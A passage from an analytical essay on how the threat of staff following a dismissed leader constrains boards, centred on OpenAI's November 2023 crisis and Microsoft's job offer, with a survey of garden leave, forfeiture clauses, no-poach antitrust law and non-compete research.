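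The same former researcher suggested that Simo had seen a chance to disrupt the lab's fundraising. This is one anonymous person's speculation, but a rival does have an incentive to pay more for a team than its work is worth if hiring it also weakens a competitor.

TCW and Thinking Machines both dismissed a leader despite the threat, and TCW had MetWest ready to step in. Boards that the threat deterred have no dismissal to study, so these cases alone make dismissal look safer than it is.

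### What rivals will pay for a team

Oaktree paid $20 million for a 20 percent stake in DoubleLine, which valued the firm at $100 million when it had little besides Gundlach and his staff. TCW paid roughly three times that valuation for MetWest, but MetWest already managed about $30 billion for clients.

AI companies have also used licence-and-hire deals, in which one company hires another's leaders and some of its staff and pays to license its technology, without buying the company itself. Microsoft made such a deal with the AI company Inflection in 2024, and Google made one with Windsurf, a maker of coding software, in 2025. Neither deal followed a leader's dismissal.

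The licence solves a problem that both DoubleLine and Uber faced. A team that moves without permission has to leave its old employer's software and secrets behind or risk years in court, but a team with a licence can continue its work. The old company also receives money that it can use to pay its investors or remaining staff. Without a licence, a board whose dismissed leader leaves with her colleagues normally gets nothing unless it wins a lawsuit.

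The licence fee is a poor measure of what the team alone is worth, because part of it pays for the technology and part may pay for the consent of investors who could otherwise sue or object. It also leaves out the salaries and shares that the buyer promises the people it hires. But these deals show that a large company may pay for a team without buying the rest of the business. Such a company can also make its offer during a dispute, as Microsoft did when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023.

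## A partner's standing offer: OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and was resisting demands to take him back when Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff in November 2023. This was a standing offer, one that a rival or partner keeps open during the dispute to hire the dismissed leader and any staff who follow. Employees could threaten to accept it, and the directors had to guess how many would.

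A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, which made the chatbot ChatGPT. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, benefits humanity. The nonprofit's directors answered to no shareholders. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business and supplied much of its computing power, but had no seat on the board.

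Much of the detail about those five days comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accuses its leaders of abandoning the mission and Microsoft of helping them. They deny it. A federal jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the filings, noted that they are a partial record, selected by Musk's side to support his claims. Witnesses were also describing events from more than two years earlier, and several had a lot of money or their reputations at stake.

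### From Friday to Tuesday

Four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research center. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, held the other two seats.

On the night of Thursday, November 16, the four directors told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. The next day she warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman at noon that he was fired. In a public statement they said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company hours later. By that night Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and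 a handful of other researchers had resigned. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

At 7:42 on Saturday morning Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, texted Altman that he had "one idea". By 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file them as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company would then fund the subsidiary and "support Sam in whatever way is needed". Nadella sent Smith's message to Altman, who replied "kk".

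That weekend the directors looked for an option of their own and discussed merging with Anthropic, a competitor, and making its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified that she thought this "an option worth considering", according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Sutskever recalled in a deposition in October 2025 that the talks were extremely brief and that Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft might have been another obstacle, since its 2019 investment gave it a right to approve any merger of the for-profit business. Unlike TCW, which had a replacement team ready when it dismissed Jeffrey Gundlach, OpenAI's directors seem to have started looking for one only after they dismissed Altman.

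On Sunday Altman reappeared at OpenAI's headquarters, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues. The offer was open to any OpenAI employee who chose to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

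On Monday, November 20, employees sent the board a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman. In the part printed in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, the signers called the directors incapable of overseeing OpenAI and warned that they "may choose to" leave. Gulf News quoted their statement that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees".

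Tech Monitor reported an early count of 505 signatures, roughly two-thirds of about 770 employees. By the end of the day, 747 had signed, or 97 percent. They included Murati, whom the board had put in charge three days earlier, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. The remaining three directors still held out. A Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times cited a person with direct knowledge of their negotiations with staff, who said the directors were ready to test whether people would really quit.

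On Tuesday Altman discussed possible directors by text with Nadella, Smith and Scott. GeekWire, using a version of the texts that showed the names, reported that Nadella objected to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon. He later testified that both had ties to companies competing with Microsoft in AI. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

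Altman eventually proposed a board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo would stay. Smith thought Summers was too risky. Altman said he could accept Summers and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could too. That night OpenAI announced that Altman was returning as chief executive under the new board. He did not regain his board seat until 2024.

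Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was formally free to do so, and Taylor similarly testified that the outgoing directors had appointed their successors. But it would have been awkward to ignore the company that was offering to employ nearly everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft's offer strengthened Altman's position against the board that had fired him and gave Microsoft a say in who would supervise him next.

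### What a new company could not have offered

Altman could have founded his own company, as Steve Jobs did after leaving Apple. But Microsoft had good answers to the questions an OpenAI employee would have asked before joining it: whether there was a job for her, what would happen to her stake in OpenAI, where the computers would come from, and whether she could continue her work.

Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, including people a new company would have been slow to hire. In the coordination model described earlier, this guarantee makes people much more willing to leave.

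Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, texted Altman and Nadella that replacing the employees' stakes in OpenAI would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested share included. The lower figure averages more than $32 million per employee, though individual stakes varied a lot, and is nearly twice what Microsoft had committed to OpenAI. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had expected a cost of about $25 billion.

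In *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, Siegler wrote that these figures were unsurprising because private share sales valued the whole company at $29 billion at the time. However, according to Fortune (2023), employees were then in the middle of a sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. At that price, $25 billion to $29 billion would be 29 to 34 percent of the company. That share is more plausible, since staff did not own all of OpenAI and Microsoft alone had a claim to 49 percent of its profits.

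According to Siegler's chronology, Scott first publicly promised on Tuesday to match the pay of every OpenAI employee who resigned. Nearly everyone had signed the letter by then. Some signers may have heard privately what Microsoft would pay, but the assurance they cited in the letter was about positions. The pay promise may have mattered more for whether they would have left than for whether they signed.

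Microsoft also had the computers. It had built supercomputers specially for OpenAI, and Nadella testified that the company could not afford a second one for its own researchers, as GeekWire reported. A new company would have had to raise billions of dollars and then wait for equipment. Sutskever described the general problem at the trial when he said, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported.

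Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology was probably the hardest thing for anyone else to match. In *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, Heath quotes a filing by Musk's lawyers on how the licence grew. In 2019 it covered a single OpenAI model. In 2021 Microsoft gained the right to sell products based on any model OpenAI developed during the agreement, and to place up to ten employees at OpenAI. In 2023 they extended the licence to all the intellectual property OpenAI had developed before or during the agreement, and doubled the number of Microsoft employees to twenty. The licence was exclusive, although OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology.

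Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI throughout. (*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the 2023 terms included AGI. But Musk's lawyers, who had every reason to describe Microsoft's rights as broadly as possible, wrote that the terms did not, and Piedmont Exedra dates AGI's inclusion to 2025.) OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and declaring it would have cut Microsoft off from future models. In theory, the directors could have used this to make Microsoft less attractive to their staff, but they would have had to claim that a 2023 chatbot company had already built AGI, and Microsoft would still have had the existing models.

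OpenAI's researchers could have avoided much of the trade-secrets trouble that DoubleLine faced, because Microsoft already had the right to use much of what they had made. Siegler notes that Microsoft would not have needed to buy a licence along with the team, as it did a few months later when it hired the leaders of Inflection. Non-compete agreements would not have held the researchers back either, since California doesn't enforce them.

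No court had to decide whether the licence would have let a Microsoft subsidiary full of former OpenAI staff continue OpenAI's unfinished research. Nadella evidently thought Microsoft was in a strong position. Asked at the trial about the possibility of OpenAI imploding, he said, "It all just doesn't disappear." He was less restrained in 2023, when he said Microsoft had the people, the computing power, the data and "everything", according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*.

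### Toner's account and Nadella's

Toner testified that Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and everyone else "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Luciano-Adams also quotes her saying the offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together. She said this gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, because the alternative was the company falling apart.

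Her reference to the mission is important because OpenAI's directors had to ask whether humanity would be better off, whereas the directors of an ordinary company would have asked how much value it would lose if the staff left. The two questions can have different answers. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied, as he remembered it, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

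A director who believes that won't be easily frightened by the company's collapse. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, with its computers and its licence, much the same people would have gone on building much the same technology after OpenAI collapsed. They would have been working for a company that answered to its shareholders, and the nonprofit's directors would have had no say. Toner doesn't spell this out in the reports of her testimony, but it is the most natural explanation of why a job offer would change her view of the mission and not just of OpenAI's finances.

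Toner had a reason to emphasize outside pressure, since the other obvious explanation for the board's defeat is that it handled the dismissal badly. Still, her account matches what bargaining theory would predict. The timing fits less well, because Microsoft made its offer on Sunday, and on Monday the directors still doubted the staff would leave and were ready to hold out. They gave way on Tuesday, so either the offer took time to have an effect or it was not enough without the other pressures on them.

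Nadella described the offer as an attempt to limit the damage. In his deposition he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing" and that the worst outcome would have been for everyone to leave and join Microsoft's competitors. At the trial he said he had wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or going to Google or Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. Siegler adds that Altman and Brockman were getting calls from the leaders of Google and Meta.

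It is less clear how hard Nadella pushed for Altman's return. On Monday, November 20, he said in interviews that he would back Altman whether he went back to OpenAI or worked at Microsoft. According to The American Bazaar's paraphrase of his testimony, Nadella had wanted to get OpenAI working again by helping Altman return to its leadership. Nadella also said he had wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". Offering all of those employees other jobs seems at odds with that aim, although it might have kept some of them from signing with recruiters during the talks.

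The two accounts are compatible. Nadella could make the offer purely out of fear of his competitors and still give Altman a threat that the board had to take seriously. The offer was believable even though nobody especially wanted to carry it out. Microsoft would rather have had Altman running OpenAI than pay $25 billion to move him and his colleagues, but if the board refused to take him back, hiring the team was better for Microsoft than losing it to Google.

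Altman had relatively little to lose by leaving. He held no direct stake in OpenAI, according to Siegler, so he did not face the financial loss that his colleagues did.

### Why 747 people signed

Employees were clearly loyal to Altman before Microsoft made its offer. Pachocki and the others resigned on Friday, and on Saturday night most of the staff publicly declared their support for Altman and Brockman, according to SemiAnalysis. The two men were also persuading employees themselves. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that directors had heard reports of them calling employees and saying, "There's been an evil coup."

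Money was another motive. The investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others were offering to buy employees' shares at the $86 billion valuation. The sale was due to end in early December, and the buyers had not yet sent any money. Fortune wrote that the deal would almost certainly fail unless Altman came back. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake", according to a summary in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023).

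For an employee with a large stake, the best outcome was probably for Altman to return and the sale to go through. Signing the letter made that more likely. If the board refused, she could go to Microsoft, which might make up some or all of what she had lost. She would want to avoid staying at a company that everyone else was leaving. She could therefore sign willingly without wanting to work for Microsoft.

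Many employees did not want to work at Microsoft. DailyAI's summary describes people who had left large companies to work somewhere faster and who considered Microsoft the slowest of them all. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". Wccftech, drawing on the same Business Insider report, adds that some people had felt pressure to sign. These accounts come from a few anonymous people who spoke after they had won, when they had nothing to lose by admitting to a bluff, so they are a poor guide to what 747 people would have done.

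DailyAI also reports that staff were ready to act on the threat but hoped to join other AI start-ups rather than Microsoft. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection invited them to "come run with us". A researcher who did not intend to join Microsoft could therefore still have been serious about leaving.

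Some of the anger was about how the board had acted. According to PYMNTS, the signers complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, even though senior leaders had tried to address its concerns. An employee could object to that without being devoted to Altman or worried about her shares.

Not everyone at OpenAI welcomed the new board that came with Altman's return. Rosie Campbell, who worked there at the time and later joined a team studying the risks of AGI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the people they replaced. Only about 23 employees had not signed the letter by Monday night, so some who signed probably shared her concern. They may have wanted the company to survive more than they wanted the new board.

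### Why Sutskever changed sides

Sutskever, the only one of the 747 who had also voted for the dismissal, explained his actions under oath in 2025. He had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year. At the request of the three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, he wrote a report that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way.

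On Monday, November 20, Sutskever wrote in a public post, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*. In his deposition, he said he had withdrawn his support for the dismissal because "I thought that OpenAI would be destroyed." At the trial he gave the same reason and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* gives his aim as "I didn't want it to be destroyed."

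None of this suggests that he had come to think better of Altman. In terms of the dismissal inequality, he may have had the same opinion on Monday as on Friday of how OpenAI would do under Altman and under a good successor, but his estimate of how many people would leave had risen from close to zero to nearly the whole company.

Sutskever's vested share in OpenAI was then worth about $4 billion, going by Lightcap's two figures, and a collapse would have wiped out most of it. He said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing it, which can't be checked. But he had the same share when he voted for the dismissal on Friday, so money alone can't explain his reversal unless he had failed to see the danger to OpenAI's value. He says roughly that he had failed to see the danger to OpenAI itself.

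### What might have happened without Microsoft

Nobody knows how many people would have moved to Microsoft, because the board gave way before anyone had to decide. The board could have been right to give way even if far fewer than the 747 signers would have left. If OpenAI's break-even departure share had been 17 percent, like that of the invented firm facing a competitor, losing about 130 of its 770 people would have canceled out the benefit of dismissing Altman. The threat would then have been strong enough even if four out of five signers had been bluffing.

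Without Microsoft's offer, OpenAI would probably still have lost a lot of people. Researchers had already resigned, and many more had said they would, before Nadella made any offer. Recruiters were also, in one investor's words, "crawling all over" OpenAI's staff. But people who left separately would have gone to Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and a dozen start-ups, or to a new Altman company with no models or supercomputer. That would have been bad for OpenAI, but much less of its work would have moved outside the directors' control, and Toner at least might have found that easier to accept.

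The board also faced pressure from investors and customers that did not depend on Microsoft. Investors could not vote out a nonprofit's directors, but they were exploring legal action, and one person at a venture fund said it might come the next day. Thrive was leading an effort to bring Altman back. Customers were inquiring at two competitors, Anthropic and Cohere, in case OpenAI stopped functioning.

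The directors also made things worse by explaining so little. As of November 20, they had not given their reasons even inside the company, according to SemiAnalysis. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement. Yet in a deposition that Heath quotes, McCauley later confirmed several specific incidents. She said, for example, that Altman had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT, and that he had falsely claimed OpenAI's lawyers said GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed no safety review.

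Some employees might have refused to sign if they had heard these claims on Friday. Others would have stood by Altman anyway, and he could have disputed the claims. The board would also have struggled to make its case while keeping Murati on its side. Sutskever said most or all of the screenshots in his report had come from her, and by Monday she was calling for the directors to resign. In hindsight, he thought an inexperienced board had rushed the process.

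A board with a prepared successor, a fuller explanation and some warning to its investors might have survived Microsoft's offer, and OpenAI's board might have failed even without the offer. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the offer made a weak position considerably worse by giving the staff somewhere to go together. Toner's account is the strongest evidence for this because she was one of the people who had to decide, but she did not claim that the offer was the only reason.

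### Microsoft's licence since 2023

Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms of the licence in an agreement they completed on October 28, 2025. Microsoft now has rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI before then. An independent panel must confirm any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI. OpenAI's board can therefore no longer cut Microsoft off by declaring AGI, though doing so was never very practical.

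By May 2026 the two companies had also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and opened all of OpenAI's products to any cloud provider. These changes do little to prevent a repeat of 2023. Microsoft's offer attracted OpenAI's staff because Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology, and it mattered little whether other companies could too.

The change may even increase the number of companies that could make such an offer. OpenAI used to depend on Microsoft for its computing power, but in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business, and it also works with several other providers. None of them is known to have a licence as broad as Microsoft's. If one of them obtained such a licence, a future board that wanted to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive would have to consider two companies that could hire the staff and let them continue their work.

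## What a board can arrange before a dispute

Besides lining up a successor, as TCW did before it dismissed Jeffrey Gundlach, a board can make several arrangements that limit the damage from a dismissal. Most require someone's signature, which the board should get long before a dispute. A leader may agree to spend a year at home when the company is hiring her, although she can ask for something in return. She won't agree once she suspects the board wants her gone.

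### Keeping a dismissed leader on the payroll

Garden leave reduces competitive harm by delaying a dismissed leader's move to a rival. A contract might require twelve months' notice from either side and let the company tell its chief executive to stay at home during that time. If the board gives notice, she keeps her salary but can't start at a competitor for a year. By then, much of what she knows about the company's plans will be out of date, and its clients will have met her successor.

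Garden leave should also slow the loss of staff. A leader on garden leave is still an employee and owes the company a duty of loyalty, which she would probably breach by making the recruiting calls that a dismissed leader in California can make the next day. In England, a wrongful dismissal could release her from her non-compete agreement, and giving full notice also avoids that risk.

The company has to pay for all this. Cooley's *US Noncompete Landscape*, which described Florida's CHOICE Act shortly before it became law, noted that a former employee could ask a judge to lift the order against her if the company had not provided the promised salary or benefits. Until June 2027, an employer in Washington can enforce a non-compete agreement against someone it has laid off only if it pays her base salary for the whole period, less whatever she earns elsewhere. One year of a chief executive's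 salary is usually small compared with the harm she could do at a competitor. Paying her for four years, the most that Florida allows, is harder to justify because her knowledge will have lost most of its value well before the end.

California is again the difficult jurisdiction. An employee with no fixed term can resign at any time, and a clause that keeps her away from competitors after she resigns looks very much like a non-compete agreement. The company could argue that she is still employed until her notice expires, but a board would be unwise to rely on that argument.

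Garden leave for the leader also doesn't stop anyone from hiring her staff. Even if Altman had been on garden leave in November 2023, Microsoft could have offered jobs to OpenAI's researchers, though fewer of them might have wanted to go without him.

### Pay that people lose by leaving

Many companies pay partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares, which gives staff a reason to stay. Vesting has much less influence on whether a dismissed leader joins a competitor, because she normally loses her unvested shares either way. To influence that choice, the company needs a forfeiture-for-competition clause, under which she loses money only if she competes.

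Delaware's courts became much more willing to enforce forfeiture-for-competition clauses in 2024. The financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald had a partnership agreement that let it withhold payments from former partners who competed with it, under a clause that JD Supra describes as lasting four years. A lower court treated the clause as an unreasonable restraint of trade. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Forfeiture-for-Competition Provision in Limited Partnership Agreement* (2024) explains that the state's supreme court reversed in January 2024 because it did not regard the clause as a non-compete agreement that a judge must test for reasonableness.

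Robert Rutledge, a less obvious target for such a clause than a financier, managed a Florida plant for LKQ, a car-salvage company, on a base salary of $109,000. LKQ gave him shares on condition that he return them, or the proceeds from selling them, if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned in April 2021 and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of the Chamber of Commerce* (2024), joined a competitor five days later. Federal courts threw out his ordinary non-compete agreement as too broad, but LKQ also sought eight years of share proceeds, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

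In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court advised the federal judges that its Cantor Fitzgerald ruling also applied outside partnerships and to money the employee had already received. It reasoned that a person under such a clause can take any job if she gives up the benefit. The court left room for an exception if an unsophisticated employee faced an extreme repayment. According to Ogletree Deakins, the case then returned to a trial court, which was to decide whether Rutledge had breached the agreements without reviewing whether they were reasonable.

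Under the Delaware opinion, courts skip the reasonableness test for a forfeiture clause "so long as the employee voluntarily terminated her employment". The federal judges had also asked whether it matters if an employee quit or lost her job involuntarily, but the Delaware court didn't decide that question. A dismissed leader may therefore still be able to argue that the clause is unreasonable, while colleagues who resign to follow her probably cannot. This makes forfeiture more dependable against the loss of staff than against the leader herself.

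Washington's ban on non-competes will rule out this option too from June 2027. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1155* (2026) will void, as a non-compete, any term that makes people return, repay or forfeit compensation because they took lawful work, or that threatens to. An employer that tries to enforce such a term will owe the employee her losses or $5,000, whichever is larger, plus her legal fees. Faegre Drinker's *Washington State Bans All Noncompete Agreements Effective June 30, 2027* advises employers to check their equity plans and bonus-repayment terms as well as their employment contracts.

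Ordinary vesting should remain enforceable in Washington, because an executive who leaves loses her unvested shares wherever she goes next. The law also exempts promises by people who buy, sell or otherwise acquire at least one percent of a business. A chief executive who receives a stake of that size might be exempt, but the legislature has told courts to read exceptions narrowly. California's ban could also void a forfeiture clause, and a company there can't rely on Delaware law to avoid the ban, since section 16600.5 applies regardless of where the parties signed the contract.

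Even a valid forfeiture clause may not hold a leader if a rich rival covers the loss. The Chamber of Commerce, which supported LKQ, told the court that new employers "often agree to backfill the forfeited compensation". It meant to reassure the court that workers could still move, but the practice should worry a board that relies on such a clause to keep a leader from joining a rival.

Shares hold a team together against ordinary competitors, but they can make a firm more fragile if one competitor can afford to match them, as Microsoft was preparing to do for OpenAI's staff. In the earlier model of employees deciding whether to leave, an employee with a guaranteed job worth 8 at a rival leaves once she sees more than a 25 percent chance of a mass exit. If the firm gives her shares worth 3 if she stays and the firm holds together, the threshold rises to 45 percent. If the rival then promises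 to replace those shares, leaving is worth 11 for certain, while staying is worth 13 if the firm holds together and 2 if it collapses. The threshold falls to 18 percent, lower than if the firm had given her no shares, because the firm's shares become worthless in a collapse and the rival's payment does not.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI went further and told departing employees that they had to sign a release to keep equity that had already vested. The release barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the release existed, according to the May 2024 Vox report quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Some had only a week to decide whether to sign.

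Fortune (2024) quoted Jacob Hilton, who had left OpenAI a little over a year earlier, as saying he signed only to avoid losing his equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, said he had given up his equity so that he would not be bound. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. But Gizmodo pointed out that he had reportedly signed some of the documents containing it.

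On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and never would, whether or not they had signed. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms. A company spokesperson made an exception for mutual non-disparagement promises.

These agreements mostly restricted speech, so they would have done little to reduce competitive harm. The threat to vested equity could have discouraged people from leaving, but Hilton's account implies that OpenAI was already using the agreements before November 2023, when 747 people threatened to leave anyway. Many of them may not have been deterred because they may not have known about the terms, which employees seem to have learned of when they were leaving.

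OpenAI dropped the agreements within about a week of the first report, though no court had ruled against it. A company whose staff have other offers and can talk to reporters may be unable to use a harsh term even where it is legal. Trying to use one may also weaken retention, because employees who think the company could cancel shares they have already earned will value all their shares less, including the unvested ones meant to keep them.

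### A partner's promise not to hire

An investor or partner could promise in advance not to hire the company's staff. Such a promise from Microsoft would have ruled out its standing offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023. Google, Salesforce and the start-ups would still have been recruiting, but none could have offered every OpenAI employee both a job and the right to continue with the same technology.

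Antitrust law makes these promises risky. In *United States v. Adobe Systems, Inc., et al* (2010), the Department of Justice sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five agreements not to "cold call" staff, meaning not to approach anyone who hadn't applied for a job. Senior executives made and policed the agreements, and nobody told the employees. Apple complained about Google's recruiting in February 2006 and March 2007, and both times Google investigated and reported back.

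The department alleged that the agreements were illegal in themselves, so it would not have to prove that they had lowered anyone's pay. The companies settled, and Boulton (2010) reported in *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban* that the settlement barred them from similar agreements for five years. The companies had promised only not to approach each other's employees first, which restricts employees less than a promise not to hire them at all.

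A restraint is more likely to be lawful if it is ancillary to a genuine collaboration, meaning that the partners reasonably need it to work together. Being partners isn't enough. Tessler (2010), in *Tech companies settle DOJ hiring inquiry*, reported that investigators were looking at promises about business partners' employees made in partnership agreements. According to the complaint, the companies' promises covered employees in every job and place, with no end date, even though the companies had managed other substantial collaborations with narrower hiring restrictions or none.

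A research company that lets a partner's engineers work in its offices could make a decent case for asking the partner not to hire the researchers on their joint project until a year after it ends, because the arrangement introduces the partner to its best people. OpenAI could have made this argument, since Microsoft had the right to place up to twenty employees there. A permanent promise covering all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees would have looked much more like the agreements of 2010.

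A board would most like its partner to promise not to hire the company's employees after any dismissal of the leader, but such a promise is hard to defend because it protects the board more obviously than the collaboration. McCarter & English's *Antitrust Guidelines for Worker-Related Business Practices* notes that no-poach agreements can lead to criminal charges under the federal guidelines of January 2025. The Federal Trade Commission has also acted against no-hire agreements between businesses, according to *Non-Compete Enforcement Is Getting More Complicated* (Banse, 2026). In California, section 16600 voids contracts that restrain "anyone" from lawful work, and an engineer could argue that this includes a contract between two companies that she never signed.

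### Narrowing a partner's licence

A company can instead limit what its partner may do with the technology. For example, a licence could let the partner sell products built on the company's existing models but not use those models to develop new ones. The partner could still hire a departing team, but the team would have to restart its research without its old code. That would make the partner's offer less appealing and the team's departure less harmful to the company's competitive position.

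The company could also suspend the licence if the partner hired more than a few of its researchers. That would be a stronger deterrent, but it would penalize hiring directly, and a regulator might treat it as a no-hire agreement. A limit on use that applies regardless of whom the partner employs seems safer.

Under either term, researchers would still keep what they remember, and proving that they used anything more could take years. The larger obstacle is that a young company in need of the partner's money and computers may have to accept a broad licence, as OpenAI did.

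### Spreading know-how and client relationships

A company can make itself less dependent on one person without the cooperation of a competitor or court. It can assign two people to every important client, let deputies run major projects, and have researchers write down methods that only a few of them know. If the leader then leaves, more clients stay, each departure does less damage, and an internal successor is likely to do a better job.

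Preparing before the dispute might have helped Saatchi & Saatchi keep more of its clients. TCW instead bought a whole firm, which few boards can do at short notice.

Sharing the leader's work has drawbacks. Two people may do what one could have done, and more of the staff will know things that competitors want. A deputy who gets to know the clients also improves her own outside option, so the company may end up with two people it is afraid to lose. The leader has good reason to delay, because sharing her contacts and knowledge weakens her position, so little may happen if directors leave the job entirely to her. Directors could ask the deputies to present their own work and note which of them can't answer questions without her.

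### Comparing the arrangements

For the invented firm whose leader would join a competitor, the break-even departure share was (100 − 70 − 20)/60, or about 17 percent. The effects in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the terms of the inequality respond.

| Arrangement | Assumed effect | Break-even departure share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Competitive harm of 20; losing all staff costs 60 | 17% |
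| Pay that staff lose by leaving | Fewer people leave; the other terms stay the same | 17% |
| Narrower licence for a partner | Competitive harm falls to 15 | 25% |
| Garden leave for the leader | Competitive harm falls to 10; her salary costs 1 | 32% |
| Partner's promise not to hire | Competitive harm falls to 10 | 33% |
| Spreading know-how and clients | Competitive harm falls to 15; losing all staff costs 30 | 50% |

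Spreading know-how works best because it reduces two of the losses at once. Halving the cost of losing staff doubles the share of staff that the firm can bear to lose. If the firm also puts the leader on garden leave, and this halves the remaining competitive harm, the share rises to 72 percent.

The ranking changes if the leader would do more harm. Suppose the harm is 32, so that dismissing her loses money even if every colleague stays. If each arrangement removes the same fraction of the harm as before, spreading know-how raises the share to only 20 percent, while garden leave raises it to 22 percent and the partner's promise to 23 percent. A firm in that position has to deal with the competitor before it considers how many staff will follow.

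Deferred pay does not change the share of staff departures at which dismissal breaks even, but it may change the board's decision by reducing the departures it expects. With the break-even share still at 17 percent, dismissal becomes worthwhile if deferred pay cuts expected departures from 25 percent of the staff to 10 percent. But if a rival replaces the deferred pay that staff would lose by leaving, more of them may leave than the board expected.

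### What the restrictions cost

A chief executive who accepts these restrictions will probably want higher pay in return, and the candidates with the best prospects elsewhere have the most reason to refuse. A company that asks every researcher for a year of garden leave may fill its posts with people competitors didn't want, which would protect it from a lift-out but leave it with weaker researchers.

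Restrictions on a whole workforce may also reduce invention. *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023), a working paper last revised in January 2026, compared patenting in American states before and after changes in non-compete law between 1991 and 2014, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. The December 2024 version reports that an average tightening of the law reduced a state's weighted patents by 16 to 18 percent, and that the effect lasted at least ten years.

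Companies spent more on research when their staff were less able to leave, as defenders of non-competes would expect. But inventors changed jobs less and fewer new businesses opened, and this loss outweighed the benefit of the extra spending. The effect was twice as large for patents that drew on other companies' work, which suggests ideas were spreading more slowly.

Johnson and colleagues found that patenting fell even in pharmaceuticals and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything, and they found no detectable change in companies' reported use of trade secrets. This suggests that companies invented less, rather than keeping more of their inventions secret. Inventions also don't seem merely to move across state lines, because the study estimated that patenting in a typical field would fall by 23 percent if every state tightened its law by the average amount.

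People who evade the restrictions by changing industry may also become less productive. Mueller's *How Reduced Labor Mobility Can Lead to Inefficient Reallocation of Human Capital* found that inventors were 67 percent more likely to move to another industry after non-competes became more enforceable. Those who moved because of the restriction became 30 percent less productive.

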